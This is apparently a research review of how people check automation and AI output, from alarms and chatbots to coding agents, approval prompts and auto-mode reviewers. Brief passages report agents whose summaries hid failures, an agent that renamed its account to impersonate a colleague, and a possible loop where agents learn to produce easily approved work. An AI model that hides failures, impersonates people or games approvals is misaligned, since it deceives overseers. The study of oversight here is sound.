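|---|---|
| Thinking that monitoring is unnecessary | −0.38 |
| High expectations of automation | −0.25 |
| General tendency to trust machines | −0.15 |
| The 1993 complacency questionnaire (12 of its 16 items) | −0.08 |
| Willingness to use automation to reduce workload | −0.07 |

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the strongest correlation, but the wording of the items makes it fairly clear that people who considered monitoring unnecessary said they would do less of it. Although these are nearly the same question, the scale accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the answers. The 1993 questionnaire accounts for less than 1%.

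This study didn't measure how people actually check automation, so it can't show whether either questionnaire predicts what they do. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the new scale against eye tracking. They mention earlier studies that linked the 1993 questionnaire to people's performance or error detection, but these measures are only indirect evidence of checking. An attitude to monitoring also doesn't show complacency in Moray's sense, because someone who thinks constant monitoring is a waste of time may be right about the system they use.

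### Railway signallers

Most participants in these experiments had used the automation for a few hours at most. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied 21 British railway signallers who had at least five years' experience with Automated Route Setting. This system uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which late train should go first. It doesn't show what it will do next, so signallers have to judge when to intervene. They can switch it off on a section of track, or set a route before the system does.

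A researcher sat with the signallers for 90 minutes at a time and recorded what they were doing every five seconds. On average, they spent 48% of their time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% doing nothing connected with signalling. Individuals differed greatly, even at the same workstation at the same time of day, with almost identical traffic. Time spent monitoring ranged from 16% to 73%. But nobody left their workstation for as long as three minutes.

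Afterwards, the signallers rated 19 statements about the system. Those who intervened least were more likely than those who intervened most to say that they trusted it, understood how it worked, and understood why it made its decisions. The two groups differed on only one of the six statements about reliability and competence. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability in real safety-critical work.

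None of the statements separated the signallers who monitored the most from those who monitored the least. So in this study, trust was related to how often people overrode the automation, but not to how much they watched it. That fits the distinction between using automation and sampling it, although with groups of only 8 and 6 people, the study could have missed a substantial difference.

The conclusion about understanding also rests on small groups, with 8 signallers who intervened little and 5 who intervened a lot. Comparing 19 statements across three activities gives 57 tests, of which about 3 would be significant by chance, and Balfe and colleagues found 9. All the signallers used the same system, so the study can't show what would happen if the system's reliability changed. Understanding could also be a result of intervening less, because a signaller who keeps setting routes before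 the system can act sees fewer of its decisions and has less chance to learn how it makes them.

Even so, there is good reason to expect understanding to matter. The signallers agreed that the system did well in normal running, but most thought it did badly during disruption. Suppose an automated adviser is wrong in 5% of cases, and all its errors come in the 10% of cases with some disruption. If checking a case is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2.5%, an operator who knows only the overall rate should check everything, while one who knows where the errors occur can check only the disrupted cases and still have a chance to catch every error.

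Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large, constant one. An operator can learn to correct for a constant error, but can only guard against an unpredictable one by continuing to check.

### A simulation in which checking reveals the truth

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, August 2026) uses a computer model to simulate what happens when people learn how reliable an AI system is only by verifying its answers. It contains no measurements of people. Each of the 400 simulated users faces 100 tasks of varying difficulty. On each task, the user can work alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify the answer, which takes more effort on harder tasks.

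Each user has a belief about how often the AI's answers are correct, partly correct or wrong. After verifying an answer, the user updates this belief with the answer's true category. After accepting an answer unchecked, they update it with a weaker and overly optimistic observation, so a wrong answer may count as partly correct. Users usually choose the option that seems best given their current belief. They never check an answer just to improve their estimate for later, although that can be a good reason to check.

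Biswas measures overreliance by how often users accept faulty answers unchecked, with wrong answers counting twice as much as partly correct ones. Even a perfect decision-maker can score above zero. If the best policy is to accept every answer from an AI that is correct 80% of the time, partly correct 10% and wrong 10%, the score is 0.10 × ½ + 0.10 × 1, or 0.15. Moray and Inagaki make a similar point about missed failures. Biswas therefore relies mainly on regret, the value users lose compared with making the best choice each time.

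Regret can be higher even when overreliance is lower. On hard tasks, overreliance was 0.28 with a poor AI and 0.12 with a good one, but regret was 0.17 with the poor AI and 0.44 with the good one. With the poor AI, the users' own answers were often bad too, so they lost less by choosing wrongly.

When users shared their experience of the AI, their beliefs became more alike, but overreliance stayed at about 0.30. Overreliance rose when seeing others accept answers unchecked made users more inclined to do the same. As Biswas strengthened this influence, the share of answers that users verified fell from 29% to 0.2% and overreliance reached 0.52, even though the users and the AI were no worse than before.

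The assumption about learning had a smaller effect. With a poor AI, average trust ended at 0.497 when users observed its answers through verification and 0.534 when they did not. The collapse in checking came mainly from social influence, which the model adds directly to the appeal of accepting an answer unchecked. The simulation can't show whether real users influence each other this strongly, which remains an open question.

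Biswas also tried to reverse the collapse in verification. Letting users see others verify raised verification from 4% to 100%, while making checks easier raised it only to 12%. But the comparison depends on how strong each change is, and the influence of seeing others verify was more than three times as strong as the harmful influence it countered. In a separate analysis of hard tasks with a poor AI, the effort of checking affected overreliance more than any other factor in the model.

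## Do people check AI answers less when the AI is more accurate?

People mostly check alarms and other conventional automation less as reliability rises. It isn't clear whether they do the same with AI answers, because few experiments vary the AI's accuracy and also record what people check. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and from experiments in which the AI was equally accurate for everyone.

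### How an AI answer differs from an alarm

A wrong AI answer can look just like a right one, unlike a faulty gauge in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, whose pointer moves off centre. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on how people deal with false information from systems such as customer-service chatbots. They point out that true and false answers can be equally fluent and confident, so the text may give a reader no reason to check.

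An AI's accuracy also varies from question to question. Railway signallers similarly found that their system worked well in normal running but badly during disruption. A chatbot that is right about 95% of the time might be wrong on 1% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular answer needs checking.

The information needed to check an answer may also be outside the system. A student using AutoCAMS could open any reading with a click, but someone who asks a chatbot about the law may have to find the statute and work out what it means. If the chatbot's answer repeats a mistake from a web page, that person may end up checking it against the same page.

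### What researchers measure instead of checking

Of the 18 studies Blanchard and colleagues classified, nearly all measured whether the AI's answer affected people's decisions, but only six looked at verification. Researchers often infer verification from the final decision, but a person who accepts a wrong answer may have checked nothing, checked a source that repeated the error, or found the right answer and believed the AI anyway.

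Some studies come close to varying accuracy, but they measure only whether people accept the AI's answers, not whether they check them. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, 1,072 people received a correction from an AI fact-checker that the researchers described as either 97% or 67% accurate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measures how much people change their answers and confidence, and the researchers told participants not to use outside sources.

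Other experiments vary the evidence and keep accuracy the same. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged facts that an AI had extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Some people had the full article, others had the three most relevant passages, and others had an AI-written explanation. The researchers recorded how long each judgement took, which is at best a rough measure of checking.

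### A chatbot that was right half the time

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) directly recorded how people checked a chatbot's answers. They asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with an answer from the chatbot, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could message the chatbot, click a web search button or use any other source, while a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

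People were no more likely to open another page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Whether they opened one depended much more on the person. Not counting pages from other AI tools, 82 people opened at least one web page for every question and 63 never opened any. Over the whole session, 72% of people opened an outside page, and 87% checked in some way, including those who only sent the same chatbot another message.

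The result suggests that participants could not tell which answers most needed a check. It doesn't show that people ignore reliability, because everyone had a chatbot with the same accuracy and six questions gave them little chance to learn how accurate it was.

People who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to check answers elsewhere, and Yazan and colleagues conclude that existing attitudes drive checking. But they measured trust at the end of the experiment, after participants had seen three wrong answers. Those who had checked were more likely to have noticed the errors, so checking may have lowered their trust.

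People still accepted wrong answers, which Yazan and colleagues call overreliance, even though they could check them. The odds of a participant answering correctly were almost eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Opening more ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had the chatbot's wrong answer to each question match the most common misleading answer in search results. Someone who searched could easily find a page that agreed with the mistake, much as the Royal Majesty's hourly chart plots agreed with the faulty GPS.

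It is harder to say that participants were overreliant in this report's sense, because that depends on what checking was worth to them. The study paid £12.50 an hour, or about 21p a minute, plus an accuracy bonus of 10p per question. If the chatbot is wrong half the time, even a perfect check earns only 5p on average, or about 14 seconds' pay. Many participants checked too much if money is the only consideration.

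The researchers also gave half of the participants a chatbot with a warm, enthusiastic style. They agreed with its wrong answers more often, but there was no sign that they checked less. Researchers who recorded only agreement could easily have mistaken this for a drop in checking.

### Checking medical answers

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found a similar pattern with harder questions. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, four of which were wrong, and logged whether each person clicked the links in an answer or searched the web.

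One group of 48 people saw the AI's answers with no information about its uncertainty. They searched the web for about a third of the questions and did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. But they accepted just over 80% of the right answers and only about half of the wrong ones, so their checks, their own knowledge or something in the answers must have helped them tell the two apart.

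Another group saw a diagram that broke the AI's reasoning into steps and gave its uncertainty about each one. They ran searches to check 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. This suggests that people can choose better which answers to check when a display shows them the AI's reasoning and uncertainty. But they searched less overall than the first group, and their final answers were no more accurate (65% correct, compared with 66%).

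### Where people looked when AI pointed to a fault

An earlier experiment shows how people can rely on an AI's explanation instead of searching for themselves. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) tracked people's eyes while they inspected pictures of chocolate moulds. Each mould held 81 bars, and at most one was faulty. A simulated AI first announced whether the mould was faulty. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposedly faulty bar. The AI was right about 70% of the time throughout, so the experiment tests the effect of the box rather than of reliability.

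The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 30 people each time. In the second version, where the faults were harder to see, a correct box cut errors from 33% to 2%. Sometimes the box marked a sound bar while the real fault was elsewhere, and then people did much worse than without a box:

| When the box was in the wrong place | Without the box | With the box |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent searching the rest of the mould | 2.6 s | 1.6 s |
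| Looked at the real fault | 75% of trials | 54% of trials |
| Judged the mould to be sound | 29% of trials | 54% of trials |

The box encouraged people to check one place and then stop. Looking too little doesn't explain every error, though. With the box, people missed the fault in 54% of these trials but failed to look at it in only 46%, so in at least 8% they looked at it and still passed the mould. Because the boxes were usually right, they still cut the error rate across all trials from 24% to 12.5%.

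In more recent studies of AI text, the best evidence can be outside the AI's answer. The medical experiment suggests that here, too, people can examine the AI's reasoning instead of looking for that evidence, since those who could see the reasoning made fewer searches. Blanchard and colleagues draw a similar distinction between sources and explanations. Sources tend to reduce acceptance of wrong answers, perhaps because they make checking easier, while explanations alone can increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers, perhaps because they make an answer feel complete.

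### Is checking a habit?

Pyae (2026) argues in *Verification Without Distrust* that checking a chatbot is a routine, like proofreading, which people can do without distrusting the chatbot at all. Researchers who study trust in automation usually assume that people check less when they trust a system more. Pyae instead treats trust as a slowly changing attitude and checking as part of how people use the tool. If Pyae is right, people might trust a more accurate chatbot more without checking it any less.

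The argument rests mainly on a survey of 153 people, mostly students who used chatbots often. Two-thirds agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it, and 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers. The correlation between double-checking and trust was 0.01. In written comments, some said they trusted chatbots and always checked them.

This is weak evidence that trust and checking are unrelated. Pyae measured each with a single question, and random error in the answers makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Five people gave the same answer to every item, so their trust and checking scores were identical. Without those five, the correlation was −0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.04). If 40% of the variation in the answers to each question was random error, a true correlation of −0.20 would appear as −0.12.

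*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less, with a correlation of −0.29. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how much people used the evidence.

A correlation of exactly zero would not show that checking is a habit either. Under the verification rule, the decision to check also depends on how serious an error would be and how hard it is to find. If people use chatbots for very different things, differences in these factors could hide the effect of trust. Pyae's results fit this explanation, since 68% of respondents said they always verify factual content but only 37% said they always verify creative ideas. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey in which 52% said they check information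 before passing it on and 39% said that high stakes prompt them to check.

The best evidence that checking depends on habit probably comes from Yazan and colleagues, who logged people's behaviour and found that many checked the AI's answer to every question and many others checked none. But the six questions were similar and came in one sitting, so people had little reason to change their approach partway through.

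Pyae recommends repeating the survey with better measures of trust, records of actual checking and people who use chatbots less. A stronger test would change the AI's accuracy while keeping the task the same. If people checked less after learning that the AI had improved, routine could not be the whole explanation. In a survey in *Alignment Debt* (2025), people who reported more kinds of trouble with AI tools also reported more checking, which may be a sign that people check less when the AI is more accurate. However, the survey relies on self-reports, and the number of kinds of trouble doesn't measure accuracy.

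### How researchers check AI-written code

Unlike most AI text, code can often be tested immediately by running it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who write code, most of them at US universities. Each researcher described one task and how they had decided whether the AI's output was acceptable, and some mentioned more than one method.

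| Method | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting its output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot it produced | 16.2% |
| Using their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Comparing the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Using a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asking a colleague or supervisor | 2.0% |

The most common check, running the code, is also one of the easiest. It quickly reveals a missing bracket or a misspelt variable, but a program can run without an error message and still drop half of the data or apply the wrong statistical test. In the verification rule, the chance that this check reveals an error is therefore high for some errors and practically zero for others. The errors it misses are a particular problem for scientists, who often don't know in advance what the right result looks like.

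Less experienced programmers were more confident in the AI than in themselves, while experienced programmers were more confident in themselves. Yet both groups reported much the same methods of checking. This gives Pyae some support, but the survey recorded only what kinds of checks people used, not how often or how carefully they checked. It also didn't measure how accurate the AI was.

People's confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to how they had checked. Someone who had only run the code could feel as sure of it as someone who had compared its results with known ones. People's confidence in their evaluation was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task.

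### Does accuracy or effort matter more?

None of these studies shows whether people check less as AI becomes more accurate. Theory gives a good reason to expect that they do, but in the same theory the effort of checking matters just as much as accuracy.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who hands a task to an AI and then chooses how hard to check the result, from 0 (no checking) to 1. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves. The net benefit of checking with effort *s* is

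(1 − *a*) · *G* · *D*(*s*) − *C*(*s*)

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, *G* is what the worker gains on average by redoing a task that the AI got wrong, *D*(*s*) is the chance that checking with effort *s* reveals an error, and *C*(*s*) is what the worker loses by making that effort. The worker finds more errors in the first hour of checking than in the second, so *D* rises quickly at first and then levels off.

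With the paper's illustrative payoffs and a worker of moderate ability, *G* is 8, *D*(*s*) is 2*s*/(1 + 2*s*) and *C*(*s*) is simply *s*. The best level of effort is then as follows:

| AI accuracy | Best for the worker | Best for the worker if checking costs half as much | Best for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.39 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

As the AI becomes more accurate, the worker should check less, and should stop checking once accuracy exceeds about 94%. The employer would prefer more checking because it loses more from an error and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort. Staff could therefore check less than their employer wants even when each of them is choosing sensibly.

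Halving the effort of checking has the same effect on the worker's best choice as doubling the AI's error rate, so whichever factor varies more in practice has more influence on whether the worker checks. An improvement from 80% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate to a quarter. The effort of a check can vary far more than that, from a few seconds to run a script to the days it might take to reproduce an analysis. Someone who uses AI for many kinds of work could therefore check one answer and accept the next mainly because the first is easier to check, even if they adjust sensibly for accuracy.

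That is a theoretical prediction, and people don't always respond to effort as predicted. In the chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students cut back on checking far more when they had an extra task than when each check took longer. To compare how accuracy and effort affect people's checking of AI answers, researchers would need to vary both in the same experiment and give people enough feedback to learn how accurate the AI is.

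The effort of checking also fails to explain some serious mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers for filing documents that cited cases an AI had made up. A lawyer can usually find out in a few minutes whether a case exists, and the penalty for citing a false one can be severe. Unless these lawyers were reckless, they probably thought an invented case was so unlikely that they saw no reason to check. If so, making the check easier would have made little difference.

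## How do people supervise AI agents that act over many steps?

An AI agent takes a goal, makes a plan and carries it out by running commands, editing files or using websites, often for many steps without help. This gives its supervisor more to check than a chatbot's answer would. The supervisor can read the plan before work starts, approve or refuse each action, read the log, run tests, or look only at the finished product. The agent usually writes a summary too, but this is weak evidence because the agent is reporting on its own work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' reports concealed their failures.

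Some checks have to come before the action. If an agent damages a file, its supervisor can restore a saved earlier version an hour later, but if the agent deletes the only copy of a database, no later check can bring it back. The square-root rule assumes that a failure does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed, so it can help with the damaged file but not the deleted database.

A single check may also have to cover a lot of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks that mostly involve software, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It isn't how long an agent works alone, because AI models usually finish much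 faster than people do, as METR (2026), the evaluation group behind the figure, explains.

The 27-hour estimate is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times used to calculate them were off by as much as people's times differ from one another. With an error that large, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Even 12 hours is more than a normal day's work, and an agent may finish it in less time than its supervisor would need to read it.

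### Errors per step and per task

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent. Its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and its chance of completing 200 is 13%. To complete 95% of 50-step tasks without an error, it could average only about one error per 975 steps.

This agent would seem nearly perfect to a person who approves single actions, but a person who reviews whole tasks would find an error in about four out of ten. Under the verification rule, *p* is 1% for a step and 39% for the task, so checking the finished task is worth as much as checking 39 single steps, provided that it reveals errors just as well and the person can still correct them.

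The same arithmetic applies to time. If errors occurred at a steady rate, a model that completes half of all 27-hour tasks would complete 97% of one-hour tasks and 81% of eight-hour tasks. A supervisor who judges an agent by short tasks will overestimate its reliability on long ones.

Real errors aren't independent. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or one false belief may spoil everything that follows. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI model read the complete logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its origin. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. If each of 50 steps had a 1% chance of error, the median first error in the runs that went wrong would come at about step 22, or 44% of the way through. Either the early steps were riskier than the later ones, or these agents made mistakes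 far more often than once in 100 steps. In 37 of the 95 runs, the fault arose while agents were setting up the task or deciding what to do, which is a reason to check their plans.

Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of the failed runs they studied, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In most of those runs no agent acted on the evidence, though a human supervisor might have. Because the study covered only failures, it isn't clear how often similar warnings appear in successful runs, and a supervisor who followed up every one might mostly find false alarms.

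They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner, over a company chat, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who checked during those turns would have read an accurate report that the agent was waiting. Of the agent's 98 actions, only two changed anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes. A supervisor checking one action at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding one of these mistakes, while a list of outside changes would have shown both at once.

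### Defects that passed the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded how people check an agent's work when it looks finished. They gave six small programming tasks to 36 people who knew at least basic Python. For each task, a coding agent wrote a single function. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, ask the agent questions and reopen the list of requirements. They also had to pass automatic checks whose contents were hidden, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

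Two of the six functions were correct, two had an obvious defect that made the checks fail, and two had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. Participants worked in two rounds, with one function of each kind per round, and saw their results after the first round.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a recorded outcome, or 39%:

| What the silent defect did | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
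|---|---|---|
| Merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Kept a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Kept the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Take the function that ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal the problem, and nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants did something beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but often nothing as specific as this. The researchers' counts show where each attempt ended:

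| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful cases, people never obtained the evidence that would have exposed the defect, even though they had made some extra effort to check in 28 of those 34. Typical general checks were rerunning the example or asking the agent to review its own code. One participant said of the automatic checks and test cases, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". In the AutoCAMS experiments, people could see the necessary readings with a click. Here they had to think of the right test or find the fault by reading the code, so a log of how much they did would be a poor measure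 of how well they had checked.

People's confidence was almost useless as a warning that they had missed a defect. It stayed between 3.83 and 4.50 while the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%, and people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of the unsuccessful cases. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on the others. But repairing a defect takes time, and finding one gives people reason to feel thorough, so neither result proves that longer checks find more defects.

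Participants' eye movements, tracked with glasses, did not reliably indicate success either. Across the group, people made fewer fixations per minute when they fixed a defect than when they missed one, but the 16 people who did both made more when they fixed the defect.

Programming skill made a clearer difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

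People fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. They were no more likely to check beyond the requirements (about 92% in the first round and 91% in the second), but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases instead of 31%. Seeing their results had made some of them suspicious, and they had also had more practice. An obvious failure may have had a similar but briefer effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the finding needs to be replicated.

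The experiment is an easy version of supervising an agent. Each task involved one short function that a participant could read in full, and four of the six functions had a defect, far more than most people would expect. In a longer job, people would leave more of the work unread. But one participant said the tasks felt low stakes, and people may check their own projects more carefully. Every participant had an equally unreliable agent, so the experiment can't show how checking changes with reliability.

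### What users approve and what they stop

Many coding agents ask permission before they act, which in principle lets the supervisor check every risky step, but people nearly always agree. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

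A high approval rate doesn't mean reviewers are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different, not because they caught an error.

In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on coding tasks, and partway through each session replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. That looks like the vigilance decrement, although the drop may also occur because testers who approve everything quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users.

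Skimming these requests could still be sensible. Suppose a request takes 10 seconds to read properly and one command in 10,000 would do serious harm. Even a person who caught every harmful command would spend about 28 hours reading for each one. That is worthwhile if the command would wipe a company's main database, but not if it would set work back by a day.

Many users skip approval requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that doesn't show them. This habit seems to grow with experience. According to The Decoder's report on a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

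### Do fewer approvals mean less oversight?

These figures may mean that experienced users focus their oversight better, letting routine actions through and stepping in when something looks wrong. But users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead, so some of the extra interruptions may simply replace refusals. The figures also count only the times when people stepped in, not how often they looked and found nothing wrong. Likewise, the British railway signallers who overrode their automation least did not necessarily watch it least.

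*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own account of the study, describes the change as gradual and takes it as a sign of growing trust. It adds that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may have been changing the settings to suit a preference they already had. Anthropic also concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle, partly because METR had estimated that one of Anthropic's models could do tasks of nearly five hours. But that estimate means the model fails about half of the tasks of that length, so it gives little reason to leave the model unsupervised on them.

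Giving up human approvals loses little if they catch few dangerous commands. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic also ran the dangerous commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 137 of the 143 that the testers had refused. Adding the testers' refusals would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it let through, where their help would have mattered most.

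Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, and its evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode when the stakes are high.

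Whether oversight improves overall depends on how people use the attention they save. They could use it to review plans, test the finished work, or check the few actions that are hard to reverse. They could also use it for something unrelated. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one of 12 regular AI users described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

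### Oversight as signal detection

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task. The overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and intervenes when there is enough evidence. This requires that cues be available and that the overseer notice them and interpret them correctly. The overseer also needs the authority and skill to intervene, and a way to intervene that can still help.

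Gaube and colleagues turned a framework into a template for describing who oversees what, and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example showed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. They did not test whether organisations that use the template catch more errors.

It fits the results of *Looks Fine to Me* fairly well. The five cases in which people misread the evidence were failures of interpretation, and the four in which they saw the defect but didn't fix it were failures of intervention. The 34 cases without revealing evidence fit less neatly, because nothing on the screen pointed to the defect until someone ran the right test or read the right line of code. The overseer had to produce the cue as well as notice it.

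Signal detection theory also separates how well people tell dangerous actions from safe ones (*d*′) from how willing they are to refuse. The paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and ordinary users refuse about 3% of all requests. If people also refuse roughly 3% of safe requests, *d*′ is only about 0.8. This estimate is crude because the two figures come from different people, but it suggests that telling people to be stricter would not help much. On the theory's standard assumptions, someone with a *d*′ of 0.8 who wanted to stop 90% of dangerous commands would have to refuse about 69% of safe ones. Making the danger easier to see in the requests would help more.

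### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that users have to pursue their own goal while overseeing an agent that produces plans and actions faster than they can read them, so they start approving without thinking. Because the agent now does the work, users also lose the skill and knowledge of the task they would need to catch its mistakes. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, which weakens oversight further.

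The paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. Its evidence is strongest for the first part of its argument, since decades of studies show that people monitor automation poorly when they have little to do. The evidence that using AI erodes skill is newer and less direct. One study it cites measured brain activity in people writing essays with AI, which is quite different from supervising an agent. The paper describes the training loop as a possibility and gives no example of one occurring. Its proposals, which include breaks, rotating duties and practice without AI, would need to be tested separately.

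*Looks Fine to Me* provides mixed evidence on whether delegating work to AI makes people worse at overseeing it. Skilled programmers caught more silent defects, so losing skill would make oversight worse. But people who often handed multi-step work to AI caught about as many as those who rarely did, and participants improved within a single session once they saw their results. With 36 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of experience, and it was far too short to measure any loss of skill.

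Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Many everyday agents may not fall into that class. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the requirements, overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. They must also stay alert to automation bias and overreliance.

Awareness of the bias is probably the least useful of these. In the AutoCAMS experiment on missed alarms, most students who received only a warning still overlooked the aid's first miss. Dissanayake and colleagues told every participant that the automatic checks were incomplete, but participants still missed most silent defects. The ability to interpret the output is closer to what those participants lacked, but people supervising agents also need to know what to test.

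## What makes operators check the right things more often?

Under the verification rule, a check is worthwhile when *p* · *d* · *L* is greater than *k*, where *p* is the chance that a particular output is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check reveals an error, *L* is the loss to the person who lets an error through, and *k* is the effort of checking. Simply telling people to check changes none of these. Accountability raises *L*, and training can raise *d*. Some displays help people judge *p*, and others reduce *k*.

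### Instructions, colleagues and accountability

That may be why instructions to verify have often failed. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had students use an automated aid in a simulated cockpit, alone or in pairs. Students who were told to verify the aid made as many errors as those who were not. Training that explained automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as individuals.

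*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) reports a similar experiment with professional pilots. Crews of two did no better than pilots flying alone. Neither training about automation bias nor a display prompt to verify automated information had a detectable effect.

The pairs did no better than individuals, so the second person can't have been adding independent checks. Two people who check independently and each miss half of the aid's errors would together miss only a quarter. Perhaps each left the checking to the other, a risk that Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring example, or perhaps both read the same message and believed it.

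Accountability worked better, but its effect depended on what people had to answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more and made fewer omission and commission errors, while those accountable for their response times or tracking did not improve in this way.

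This suggests that people check more when checking helps them meet the goal they expect to be judged on. It also fits the model by Huang and colleagues, in which staff check less than their employer would like. An employer who rewards speed could widen that gap. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations stop rewarding the people who oversee AI agents for how much work they approve, though they haven't tested this.

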